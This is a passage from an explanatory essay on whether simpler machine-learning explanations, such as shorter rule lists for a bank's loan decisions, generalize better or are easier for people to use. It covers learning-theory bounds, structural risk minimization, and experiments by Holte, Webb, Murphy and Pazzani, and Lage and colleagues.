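Consider one list of rules that the bank fixed before looking at the data. Assume that the m past applications are independent draws from the same population as future ones. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the list's true error exceeds its past error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). But a program picks its list from a whole class H after seeing the data, and it may pick one that was merely lucky. If the class contains |H| lists, the chance that the gap exceeds ε for any of them is at most |H| × e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

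ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every list in the class is at most its past error plus ε.

With 100 possible rules per position and a default of "approve" or "decline", there are 2 × 100ᵏ lists of k rules. The table shows ε for δ = 0.05, with each length taken alone:

| Length of list | Lists in the class | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 |
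|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rules | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 20 rules | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.219 | 0.069 | 0.022 |

With 1,000 applications, going from five rules to twenty adds 0.103 to the possible gap, or about 0.007 per rule. With 100,000 applications, it adds only 0.0007 per rule. A penalty based on this guarantee therefore shrinks as data accumulate, unlike a fixed λ. Over this range, λ = 0.005 matches the average increase per rule only if the bank has about 1,900 applications. The increase also varies with the number of rules. With 1,000 applications, the first rule adds 0.021 and the twentieth adds 0.005.

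The amount of data can change which explanation is best. Suppose the bank's sets A, B and C are rule lists from these classes, and their accuracies come from the past applications that the program learned from. Adding ε to the error of each gives:

| Error plus ε | A (3 rules) | B (8 rules) | C (20 rules) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1,000 | 0.164 | 0.187 | 0.249 | A |
| m = 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.099 | B |
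| m = 100,000 | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.052 | C |

A clerk finds twenty rules equally hard to read however much data they were learned from. An analyst who penalizes length to make the rules easier for the clerk to read can therefore keep the penalty weight λ fixed as the data grow, but one who penalizes length to improve prediction has to lower it.

These figures are upper limits that hold for any population. Sterkenburg acknowledges that such limits are too pessimistic for many real problems. The true gap is often much smaller, so a program that minimized these sums could choose lists that are too short.

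### Structural risk minimization

If the analyst chooses the length after seeing the data, the guarantee has to hold for all lengths at once. Structural risk minimization, developed by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, achieves this by fixing a sequence of classes in advance and giving each class n a weight w(n), where the weights sum to at most 1.

The method also works for infinite classes, where ln|H| is infinite. It replaces the number of hypotheses with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain all rules of the form "decline if debts exceed t% of income". For one applicant, some value of t gives "decline" and another gives "approve". For two applicants with different debt-to-income ratios, no value of t gives "decline" for the applicant with the lower ratio and "approve" for the other,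 so the VC dimension is one.

The method returns the hypothesis with the lowest sum of past error and a penalty. In a preprint on regularization, the general name for such penalties, Sterkenburg gives the penalty, up to a constant factor, as

√((VCdim(Hₙ) − ln w(n) − ln δ) / m)

It is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension or a lower weight, and it shrinks as m grows.

Sterkenburg's justification is a means-ends argument. The analyst wants a guarantee that the chosen hypothesis is close to the best available and that its past error is a good indication of its true error. When the available hypotheses are too varied for a single class to give a useful guarantee, the analyst can get one by dividing them into simpler and more complex classes and giving up some fit for simplicity. This does not require believing that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald,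 who says that a strategy of choosing simple models for small samples can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false.

The strategy might be clever because the guarantee improves a lot if a short list turns out to be enough, and worsens only slightly if the bank needs a long one. With 1,000 applications and all lists of up to twenty rules in a single class, ε is 0.219 whichever list the program returns. If the analyst instead gives each of the twenty lengths a weight of 1/20, ε falls to 0.122 for a list of five rules and rises to 0.222 for a list of twenty. Sterkenburg calls this luckiness, a term he takes from Grünwald. In Sterkenburg's example, with a hundred nested classes, the limit for the 25th is about half the limit for all of them together.

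Keeping the loss small helps little if the guarantee was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg replies that the analyst will usually find out when this is so. If the method returns a short list with a high past error, its true error is probably high too. If it returns a list from far along the sequence, the sequence was probably a poor match for the problem. In either case the analyst can choose different classes.

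John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects to arguments from simplicity in general. He believes that "simple" stands in for background facts about the subject, and that only those facts justify the conclusion. If so, structural risk minimization succeeds only where the analyst has put the right hypotheses early in the sequence. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantee is stronger in that case. But he does not consider the argument circular, because the method still gives a guarantee when the analyst has guessed wrong.

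### A small class need not contain short rules

The formula for ε depends on the number of lists in the class but not on their length. Before seeing any data, the bank could draw 20 billion lists of twenty rules at random and tell the program to choose among those. With 1,000 applications, ε would be 0.116, the same as for all the lists of five rules. Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978 about his own results linking simplicity to credibility. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that any other collection with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

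Short lists have the advantage that there are fewer of them, so a limit on length is an easy way to get a small class, and it may often be a sensible one. Sterkenburg thinks this could help explain why preferring simple hypotheses tends to work, but he does not consider it a justification, because the theory does not connect small classes with simple members.

A small class of rule lists is also no use if none of them is accurate. Suppose the best list of five rules has a true error of 20%. With enough data, a program limited to five rules will reliably find a list with an error close to 20%. The guarantee covers how close the program gets to the best list in the class. The analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to judge whether the class contains a good list.

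Capacity is a property of classes, so a single explanation has none of its own. This leads to the subfamily problem, which Forster and Sober raised in 1994. After seeing the data, the analyst could write a long list of rules that fits every past application and put it in a class by itself. With |H| = 1 and 1,000 applications, ε would be only 0.039, so the long list would seem to carry almost no penalty. Sterkenburg answers in his preprint that the guarantee applies only to classes chosen before sampling.

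This reply limits what the bank can infer from the length of an explanation. If a program chose the best-fitting list from all those of up to twenty rules and returned one with five, ε is 0.219. If the analyst had limited the program to five rules in advance, ε is 0.116, even though the two lists could be identical. To know how far to trust the past error, the bank needs to know what else the program could have returned, including any conditions it considered and dropped after looking at the same data.

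Another objection is that capacity doesn't measure simplicity. The sine functions described earlier have one parameter but unlimited capacity, and Vapnik concluded that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for the fewest parameters, should perhaps be discarded. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni prefer to say that structural risk minimization trades fit against "something else". Sterkenburg replies that people's intuitions differ. A class that can fit any data is complex in an ordinary sense.

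That reply is a persuasive defence of capacity, but it does not justify counting features. An explanation that uses only income may still approve applicants in many separate income bands. The class of such explanations with up to b bands has VC dimension 2b, and with no limit on the number of bands the VC dimension is infinite. A class of explanations that use only one feature can therefore have unlimited capacity, just as a class with one parameter can.

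If every feature is a yes-or-no question, limiting their number does limit capacity, though the right penalty is far from constant. Suppose an explanation may use any three of twenty such features and combine them in any way. With 1,000 applications and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.088. It rises to 0.170 with six features and 0.430 with nine, because each extra feature doubles the number of different kinds of applicant. A constant charge per feature would be too high for the first few or too low for the later ones. (A limit on the number of rules as well would slow the increase.)

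All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling past ones, and they apply only to prediction. Sterkenburg also notes that some very large models predict well despite their enormous capacity and lack of an explicit penalty, which this theory does not explain.

### Is "simplicity" any help with decisions?

The economist Charles Manski rejects the razor more broadly. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he calls the word "simplicity" vague and says he knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines the word. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature. Elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies, and individual people combine into firms and nations.

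A count of rules is not vague once the analyst has fixed the form and the permitted features. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be well defined for algorithms that differ in computational complexity. They also quote Sterkenburg's statement that his argument does not assume that the truth is simple, so the two sides agree on that point. The vagueness arises in going from the razor to a count, because someone who accepts that simpler is better could still count rules, conditions, features or bits.

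Manski's further objection applies even to a precise count. People want knowledge to make good decisions, and he finds no account of how choosing the simplest hypothesis helps them do so. He asks why a scientist should choose a single hypothesis at all, rather than keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, work out what each one predicts, and choose an action based on the full range of predictions.

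Suppose a list of five rules and a list of eight fit a bank's past data equally well, but the shorter list predicts that an applicant will repay a loan and the longer one predicts default. A repaid loan earns the bank $1,000, and a default costs it $5,000. If the bank follows Occam's razor, it approves the loan. If it has no other reason to trust either list and wants to limit its worst mistake, it declines, because wrongly approving would lose $5,000 and wrongly declining would forgo only $1,000. If a default cost only $500, the same reasoning would favour approval, even though the lengths of the lists would not have changed.

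## Do simpler rules predict better?

Learning theory guarantees a limit on how far a short rule list's error on new cases can exceed its error on past cases. It does not show that short lists usually predict better than long ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. In the first, simplicity is a goal in itself, so if two models predict new cases equally well, the simpler one is preferable because people can understand it. In the second, simplicity is a sign of accuracy, so if two models fit the past data equally well, the simpler one is expected to make fewer errors on new data. Domingos accepted the first version and rejected the second. The experiments below concern only the second.

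### One feature against a full tree

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared decision trees with rules that use a single feature. Holte's program, 1R, builds one rule from each feature and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. If the feature is a number, such as a debt ratio, 1R divides its range into intervals and gives each interval an output. The decision trees came from C4, a program that grows and prunes trees much as CART does.

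Holte used 16 datasets, most of them standard tests in machine learning. He trained both programs on a random two-thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 such splits. Seven of the datasets show the range of outcomes:

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common class | One feature (1R) | Full tree (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
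| Iris flowers | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

C4's full tree was more accurate than 1R on all 16 datasets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 3.1 without the chess and soybean data. When Holte restricted C4 to one-feature rules, these were never more accurate than its usual pruned trees. People often cite his experiment in favour of simple rules. It shows that using a single feature often loses little accuracy, which is a reason to aim for simplicity but not to treat it as a sign of accuracy.

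A small gap in accuracy can also mean a large relative difference in errors. On the thyroid data, 1R was 97.2% accurate and C4 was 99.1% accurate, so 1R made about 28 errors per 1,000 cases and C4 made about nine.

The result is more relevant to counting features than to counting rules. A one-feature rule for the mushroom data has nine leaves, one for each value of the feature, and would count as nine rules. Across the 16 datasets, one-feature rules have about four leaves on average. The longest path in C4's trees averaged 6.6 questions, so each question beyond the first came with about one extra percentage point of accuracy. At Rosenfeld's example weight of 0.005 per question, the full trees would still score higher on average, though only slightly if chess and soybeans are excluded.

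Chess was hard for 1R because it uses only one feature, and 35 of the 36 features have only two values, so each can only divide the positions into two groups. An expert had designed these features to make the problem easy for a tree-building program, which could combine them. In *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) extended 1R because learning programs often dismiss as irrelevant a feature that is highly relevant in combination with others.

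Holte also cites earlier studies in which short rules predicted more accurately. Weiss and colleagues found in 1990 that rules with at most two features outperformed more complex ones on four of five datasets. In Mingers's study of pruning, the method that gave the most accurate trees left only two or three leaves in four of five domains.

### Bias and variance

A short rule can win even if it is wrong about the world. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain this by dividing a model's expected error on new cases into three parts:

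total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance are defined over models fitted to many samples of the same size. Bias is the difference between the average of these models and the truth. Variance measures how much the individual models differ from their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. Each increase of one in a polynomial's degree gives the curve one more adjustable number. Every increase improved the fit to the sampled days, but the error on the other days fell at first and then rose, and was lowest at degree four.

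They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree three, so that they could separate the parts of the error, and again drew samples of 30 noisy observations. Curves of degree one or two were biased because they cannot follow the true pattern. Curves of degree three or more can follow it, but they fit more of the noise in their own samples as the degree increased. Degree three predicted best, and degree two predicted better than degree ten even though it could not match the true pattern.

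The same calculation works for a bank. Suppose that salaried applicants repay 75% of the time and self-employed applicants 65%, and that the bank has equal numbers of both in its records. It can estimate a separate rate for each group, or ignore the type of job and use one rate for everyone. The single rate has a bias of 0.05 for each group, but it uses twice as many records, which halves the variance. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both methods, the errors are:

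| Past applicants per group | One rate: bias² + variance | Two rates: variance only | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0025 + 0.0052 = 0.0077 | 0.0104 | One rate |
| 100 | 0.0025 + 0.0010 = 0.0035 | 0.0021 | Two rates |
| 200 | 0.0025 + 0.0005 = 0.0030 | 0.0010 | Two rates |

The two methods predict equally well at about 42 applicants per group. With fewer applicants, the bank predicts better by ignoring the type of job, even though that feature matters. The simpler method's success with few records is therefore not evidence that the type of job is irrelevant.

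### Heuristics that ignore information

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main evidence comes from rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing which of two things scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. Take-the-best works in three steps:

1. Rank the features by how often each one, used alone, picked the right answer in past comparisons.
2. Go down the ranking until a feature distinguishes the two objects, for example because only one city has a team in the top football league.
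3. Choose the object that this feature favours, and ignore all the remaining features.

Another heuristic, tallying, uses every feature but gives them all the same weight. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared tallying and take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights, on 20 problems from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both heuristics were more accurate on new cases, and take-the-best was the most accurate. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression.

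Regression may have been a weak comparison, so Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, compare take-the-best with two tree-building programs, C4.5 and CART, and with a method that copies the answer from the most similar past case. They use four problems, which concern city populations, house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the number of species on the Galapagos islands. Take-the-best outperformed the other methods at most or all sample sizes in each problem. But the samples were small, since even the largest problem had fewer than a hundred objects, and low variance helps most when samples are small.

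A feature-count penalty would hardly have captured what made these heuristics successful. Tallying and regression both used 7.7 features on average, so they would get the same penalty, even though tallying doesn't need fitted weights. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 features per comparison, which reduces the work for each decision, but the features it needs vary from case to case. A full description of the procedure would have to list all the features in order, so its count would also be 7.7.

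### The match between a rule and its environment

Rosenfeld cites Gigerenzer and Brighton for the idea that the world is orderly enough for simple rules to capture it, but they actually argue that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, and that its accuracy depends on how well it matches the structure of the problem and the amount of data. Tallying, for example, does well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are at most ten objects for each feature, and the features are correlated. These conditions can hold in a complex world that is too noisy or too sparsely observed for anyone to learn its complexities.

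They tested the point in two artificial environments by comparing take-the-best with a "greedy" version, which ranks each feature by its performance on the comparisons that earlier features left undecided. This ranking takes more computation. In one environment, the features were unrelated to each other, and each mattered more than all the less important ones combined. Take-the-best has no bias there, because a simple ranking captures the truth exactly, but it still predicted worse than the greedy version. Take-the-best predicted better in the other environment, where every feature was as closely correlated as possible with the answer.

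The simple method therefore predicted worse in an environment that its form described perfectly. Variance accounted for nearly all the difference between the two versions in both environments. Both versions rank the same features, so counting features could not have shown which would predict better.

### Every tree that fits the data

Comparing programs is an imperfect test of Occam's razor because programs differ in more than the length of what they produce. A program that picks poor questions needs more of them and also predicts worse, so large trees and high error can occur together without one causing the other. Murphy and Pazzani (1994) avoided this problem in *Exploring the Decision Forest* by using a parallel computer to build every decision tree that classified all the training cases correctly, then comparing the trees by size.

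Murphy and Pazzani's main problem had five yes-or-no features, X, Y, Z, A and B. The correct output was "yes" if X, Y and Z were all true or if A and B were both true. The smallest tree that expresses this has eight questions. They drew 20 of the 32 possible cases for training, kept the other 12 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Thousands of trees could fit a training set, including an average of about 5,000 with 13 questions.

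Average error rose steadily as tree size increased from seven questions to 16, as Occam's razor would suggest. But among the smallest trees, those with five questions were more accurate on average than those with four, and those with seven were more accurate than those with six. This result held after Murphy and Pazzani discarded unrepresentative training sets.

They also trained trees on 31 of the 32 cases and tested them on the one left out. No tree with fewer than eight questions can classify all 32 cases correctly, so one that gets the 31 training cases right must get the last one wrong. Preferring the smallest tree therefore guarantees an error whenever a tree that small fits the training cases.

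In another 1,000 trials with 20 training cases, they asked which size was the best choice, given the size of the smallest tree that fitted:

| Smallest tree that fits | Number of trials | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 questions | 49 | The smallest tree |
| 3 or 4 questions | 317 | A tree with 5 questions |
| 5 questions | 351 | The smallest tree |
| 6 or 7 questions | 282 | A tree with 8 questions |
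| 8 questions | 1 | The smallest tree |

A larger tree was the better choice in 599 of the 1,000 trials. When the smallest tree had six questions, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21%. Knowing the size of the correct tree would not have been a reliable guide either, because when the smallest tree had five questions, it was a better choice than a tree with eight.

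In these experiments, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees that fitted the data was still more likely to be the more accurate, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. When the correct rule used only one or two features, the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy and Pazzani conclude that whether to prefer the simpler tree depends on which rules one is likely to meet, but they recommend it to anyone who knows nothing about the subject. The problems were mostly artificial, and they were tiny because building every tree is impossible for larger ones.

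### Adding branches that change nothing in the past data

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested the razor on larger, real datasets. He defined it as the claim that if two plausible classifiers give the same output for every training case, the simpler one will more often than not be more accurate on new cases. He wrote a program that makes trees from C4.5 longer without changing their outputs on the training data.

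The program looks for regions that contain no training cases. Suppose a tree approves applicants with low debts, because the three such applicants in the data all repaid, and none of the three had missed many payments. Suppose also that five other applicants had missed many payments, and all five defaulted. The tree would approve a new applicant with low debts and many missed payments, although the bank has never seen one. Webb's program compares the evidence for each output with the formula

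(cases with that output + 1) / (all cases + 2)

The three low-debt applicants give 4/5, or 0.80, for approval. The five with many missed payments give 6/7, or 0.86, for declining. The program therefore adds a branch that declines such applicants, and the tree still gives every past applicant the same answer.

Webb applied this to 13 datasets, each split 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with both pruned and unpruned trees. The extra branches increased the number of nodes by about half in most cases. There was a statistically significant gain in accuracy in 15 of the 26 comparisons and a significant loss in two. Both losses were on the thyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.

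The gains were small, and the 100 splits of each dataset reuse the same records, so the tests probably overstate how certain they are. But the direction is consistent, and Webb's tables also allow a comparison with pruning, which makes trees shorter:

| Dataset | Unpruned | Unpruned, branches added | Pruned | Pruned, branches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 70.2% (165 nodes) | 71.3% (239) | 72.2% (112) | 72.8% (164) |
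| Credit rating | 82.2% (118 nodes) | 83.0% (178) | 84.1% (51) | 84.6% (78) |
| Heart disease | 72.8% (67 nodes) | 74.4% (100) | 74.1% (45) | 74.8% (68) |

Pruning and adding branches both made the trees more accurate, although pruning shortened them and adding branches lengthened them. On all three datasets, the best tree came from doing both. Pruning removes branches with little support in the data, while Webb's program adds branches for which there is evidence elsewhere in the tree. In each case, the evidence for a branch was a better guide to accuracy than the length of the tree. Webb's web page *Occam's razor in machine learning* reports a later analysis in which the original program worked mainly by reducing variance, which is the benefit people usually expect from shorter models.

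A defender of the razor could reply that Webb chose his branches carefully, and that adding branches at random would probably do harm. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks longer trees are better in themselves, but it does not show that the razor is a good guide for someone who, like Webb, has further evidence to use.

A penalty of 0.005 per rule would have outweighed Webb's improvements. On the diabetes data, his program added about 26 leaves to the average pruned tree and raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about 0.0002 per leaf. The penalty is more than twenty times that gain. The bank might still refuse to print 26 more rules for such a small improvement, but it would do so to save its clerks time.

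### Length, or the number of models tried?

Domingos proposed that complex models often overfit because the program tried many models before picking one, not because they are long. Programs that consider long models usually have many more models to choose from, so length and overfitting tend to appear together.

Short rules can overfit in the same way. Suppose a bank tests 100 unrelated one-condition rules on 100 past applicants, and every rule is useless, with a 50% chance of being right about any applicant. A particular rule has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right, but the chance that at least one rule does so is about 94%. A program that picks the best rule would then report an accuracy of 60% or more for a rule no better than a coin toss. A single ten-condition rule that the bank wrote down before looking at the data would avoid the risk that comes from picking the best of many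 rules.

Zahálka and Zelezný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, tested the proposal with polynomial models on 30 standard datasets. Their results supported Domingos at the 5% significance level. They also found it difficult to separate a model's complexity from the number of models searched, because a search among complex models normally involves more models. A limit on length may therefore still reduce overfitting in practice, because the program tries fewer candidates. Penalizing the length of the final explanation after searching through millions of others gives much less of that benefit.

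### Large models with low variance

Averaging is the clearest case in which size and variance part company. A random forest grows many trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. If each tree's prediction has variance v, and the predictions of any two trees have correlation r, the average of k trees has variance

v × (r + (1 − r) / k)

If the trees' predictions have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3, averaging 100 trees reduces the variance from v to about 0.31v and leaves the bias unchanged. If each tree has 20 leaves, the forest contains 2,000 rules. At λ = 0.005 and c = 1, its penalty would be about 10, while the highest possible accuracy is 1.

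It is harder to explain why very large neural networks predict well. Many have enough adjustable numbers to fit training data with randomly assigned outputs, yet they predict well when trained on the real outputs. One proposed explanation is that the training method favours some of the many solutions that fit. For example, suppose a model has one weight for each of two features, the features were equal for every past applicant, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. If training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, it changes both by the same amount at each step and ends with both at 0.5.

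Splitting the weight evenly between the two features gives the smallest sum of squared weights, whereas a feature-count penalty favors weights of 1 and 0. The even split may also predict better. If the two features later contain independent measurement errors of the same size, it halves the variance those errors cause. Favoring small squared weights is a sort of simplicity, but it spreads weight over features instead of dropping them. How far the account carries over from such small models to large networks is still an open question.

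### When a short model is among the best

A short model may predict about as well as the best model available, even if short models do not predict better in general. The Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains all the models whose error is within a chosen distance of the lowest. The hundreds of nearly optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues found for home-equity loans are an example. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains a model that people can understand.

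Holte's figures give a rough idea of how often that happens with extremely simple models. His one-feature rules were within one percentage point of the full tree on three of the 16 datasets, within three points on nine, and within five points on 11. On the other five, the gap ranged from 5.7 to 31.6 points.

Noise in the outcomes makes such near-ties more common. Suppose each recorded outcome has a probability q of being the opposite of what the applicant's features would lead one to expect. A model that would otherwise have accuracy a then has accuracy

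a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q = q + a × (1 − 2q)

If noise flips each binary outcome with probability q, the accuracy gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With q = 0.2, a gap of five percentage points becomes three. Loan repayment depends on illness, divorce and other events that application forms don't record, so a short rule list has a better chance of coming close to a complex model's accuracy there than in chess, where the features determine the outcome.

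But a large Rashomon set may not contain a short model. For the device with four switches, dropping any one of the eight rules misclassifies one of the 16 settings, an error of more than six percentage points. The bank can find out which kind of problem it has by fitting a short list and the most accurate model it can build, then comparing them on applications not used to fit either one. If the short list is half a percentage point less accurate, choosing it for its readability means five more wrong decisions in every 1,000.

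## Do people understand and prefer shorter explanations?

A bank that accepts five more wrong decisions in every 1,000 to get a readable rule list should know what its staff gain in return. There are four possible gains:

- speed: clerks apply the list in less time;
- correct use: they make fewer mistakes in applying it;
- preference: they like it more, or find it more convincing;
- better decisions: they judge applicants better with its help, for example by noticing when the list is wrong.

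People who can apply a short set of rules quickly and correctly won't necessarily notice when the rules give the wrong answer. For example, a clerk may apply three rules without error and still approve an unusual applicant who should have been rejected.

### How long each extra line takes

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly and correctly people used decision sets in six online experiments. They wrote the rules by hand about imaginary aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rules specified which foods an alien wants in which circumstances in the "recipe" domain, and rules of the same form linked symptoms to drugs in the "clinical" domain.

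Participants saw three observations about an alien with each question, and the rules stayed on the screen. In simulation questions, they used the rules to work out what the system would recommend. In verification questions, they checked a given recommendation against the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one observation were different.

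The experiments varied the size of the rules (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output), the number of times each input condition appeared, and the number of cognitive chunks, the researchers' name for newly defined concepts. In an example from the group's earlier study, one line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later line uses "windy" as a condition. A chunk could be explicit, with a name and its own line, or implicit, with the full wording repeated wherever it applied.

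The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers, with the domains as the paper's tables label them:

| Change to the explanation | Recipe | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Input conditions appear once more | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Chunks implicit instead of explicit | −7.9 | −13.0 |

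Both effects of chunks were statistically significant in both domains, and repetition was significant in neither. For lines and output terms, the paper's text and tables disagree. According to the text, both had a significant effect only in the recipe domain. In the tables, the p-value for lines is 0.003 in the recipe domain and 0.00001 in the clinical one, and only the clinical result is significant after correction for the large number of tests. Output terms are also significant only in the clinical domain after correction. Three other statements in the text disagree with the tables in the same way, so the two domains are probably swapped in either the text or the tables. This matters little here, because the estimates for lines are so similar in the two domains.

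The type of question affected response time more than the length of the rules did. In the experiments on size, lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question. A clerk who has to tell applicants what would change the bank's decision therefore has a harder job than one who only applies the rules, and shortening the rules would not remove most of the difference in time.

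### Does length cause mistakes?

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the study's sample and instructions weaken that evidence. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules. The instructions also put accuracy first and speed second, so participants could take longer over harder explanations. The researchers expect that with a time limit, the explanations that slowed people down would cause errors instead.

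The group's earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), is less reassuring. The researchers used only verification questions, with rules of 2, 6 or 10 lines, and kept 452 of the 600 people they recruited. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to response time, about three times as much as in the later study. Accuracy also fell as the rules got longer, but after correction for multiple tests the fall was significant only in the clinical domain.

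The estimated effect on clinical accuracy is −0.017 per line, which is probably a drop of 1.7 percentage points in the share of correct answers. On that reading, accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower with ten lines than with two. Narayanan and colleagues describe their weights for accuracy as logistic, which would make the number a change in the log-odds of a correct answer, but so small a change could not have been statistically significant with 73 people answering 12 questions each.

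In the clinical domain, people were more accurate but slower when explanations had more chunks. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people concentrate while others only lead to errors, but their experiments cannot separate the two.

### Fewer long lines or more short ones?

In both studies, people answered faster when a concept's full wording stayed inside the line than when the concept had a name. The researchers had expected names to save time by letting the reader work through several simple lines instead of a few complicated ones.

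Naming concepts slows readers partly because each name needs a line to define it. Explanations in the 2019 study had three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. At 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per line, those lines account for only about three seconds of the 8-to-13-second delay. The rest may come from having to look in two places. A reader can skip most rules in a decision set after glancing at their conditions, but every question in this experiment required all the chunks, so nobody could skip a definition.

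The concepts also had no meaning outside the experiment. Participants had to learn on the spot that "windy" meant "checking the news or coughing". A loan officer who already uses the word "overstretched" would not have to learn it. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster, and they suggest testing familiarity in future experiments.

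Counting rules would rank the two versions correctly here because the faster one has fewer lines, but only by accident. Counting conditions would favor the slower version, because it states each concept once instead of repeating it.

### Learning from an explanation

In these studies, people could consult the rules while they answered. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested what people learn from an explanation once they can no longer see it. Participants saw two examples of a category, such as slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation. They then classified six new cacti without any explanation, and did the same for flowers and mushrooms.

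The full explanation listed every attribute that led to the classification. A second version left out attributes that did not help to tell the cases apart, such as spiky leaves when all the flowers have them. A third kept every attribute but grouped values with the same effect, giving a flower's habitat as "water or mud" instead of "water". A fourth left out the unhelpful attributes and also grouped values.

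Grouping raised accuracy compared with the full explanation, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016), but removal alone did not. People who got both changes answered faster than those who got the full explanation and those who got grouping alone. Confidence did not differ significantly between the versions.

So the change that improved understanding would not improve an explanation's score under any count penalty. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", but the reader then knows what to do with a muddy flower. With the shorter explanation, the reader had to guess whether a missing attribute was irrelevant or just unmentioned.

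The study is small, with 99 participants in very unequal groups. Only 15 people saw the version with removal alone, so the study could have detected only a large effect for that version. The overall test for accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). Saribatur and colleagues add that the full explanations may already have been so simple that shortening them made no difference.

### Do people read the explanation at all?

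Participants in the alien experiments had to use the rules because nothing else on the screen gave the answer, but a clerk who sees the bank's recommendation next to its explanation can skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), most participants did not read every explanation in detail. Their initial choices were right 65.4% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than twenty. Shortening an explanation from eight rules to five may make no difference to people who only glance at it.

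Others do spend time on explanations, though not always where it would help. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text and images as explanations of a clinical system's advice. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and images, but they spent no longer on cases where the explanation was incorrect. The experiment varied the type of explanation, not the number of parts, so it provides little evidence about how much time one more rule would add.

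### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested feature counts more directly, in four experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. In the main design, only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

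The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, a feature-count penalty would be 0.005 for the two-feature model and 0.035 for the eight-feature model. If shorter explanations help people, those who saw the two-feature model should do best.

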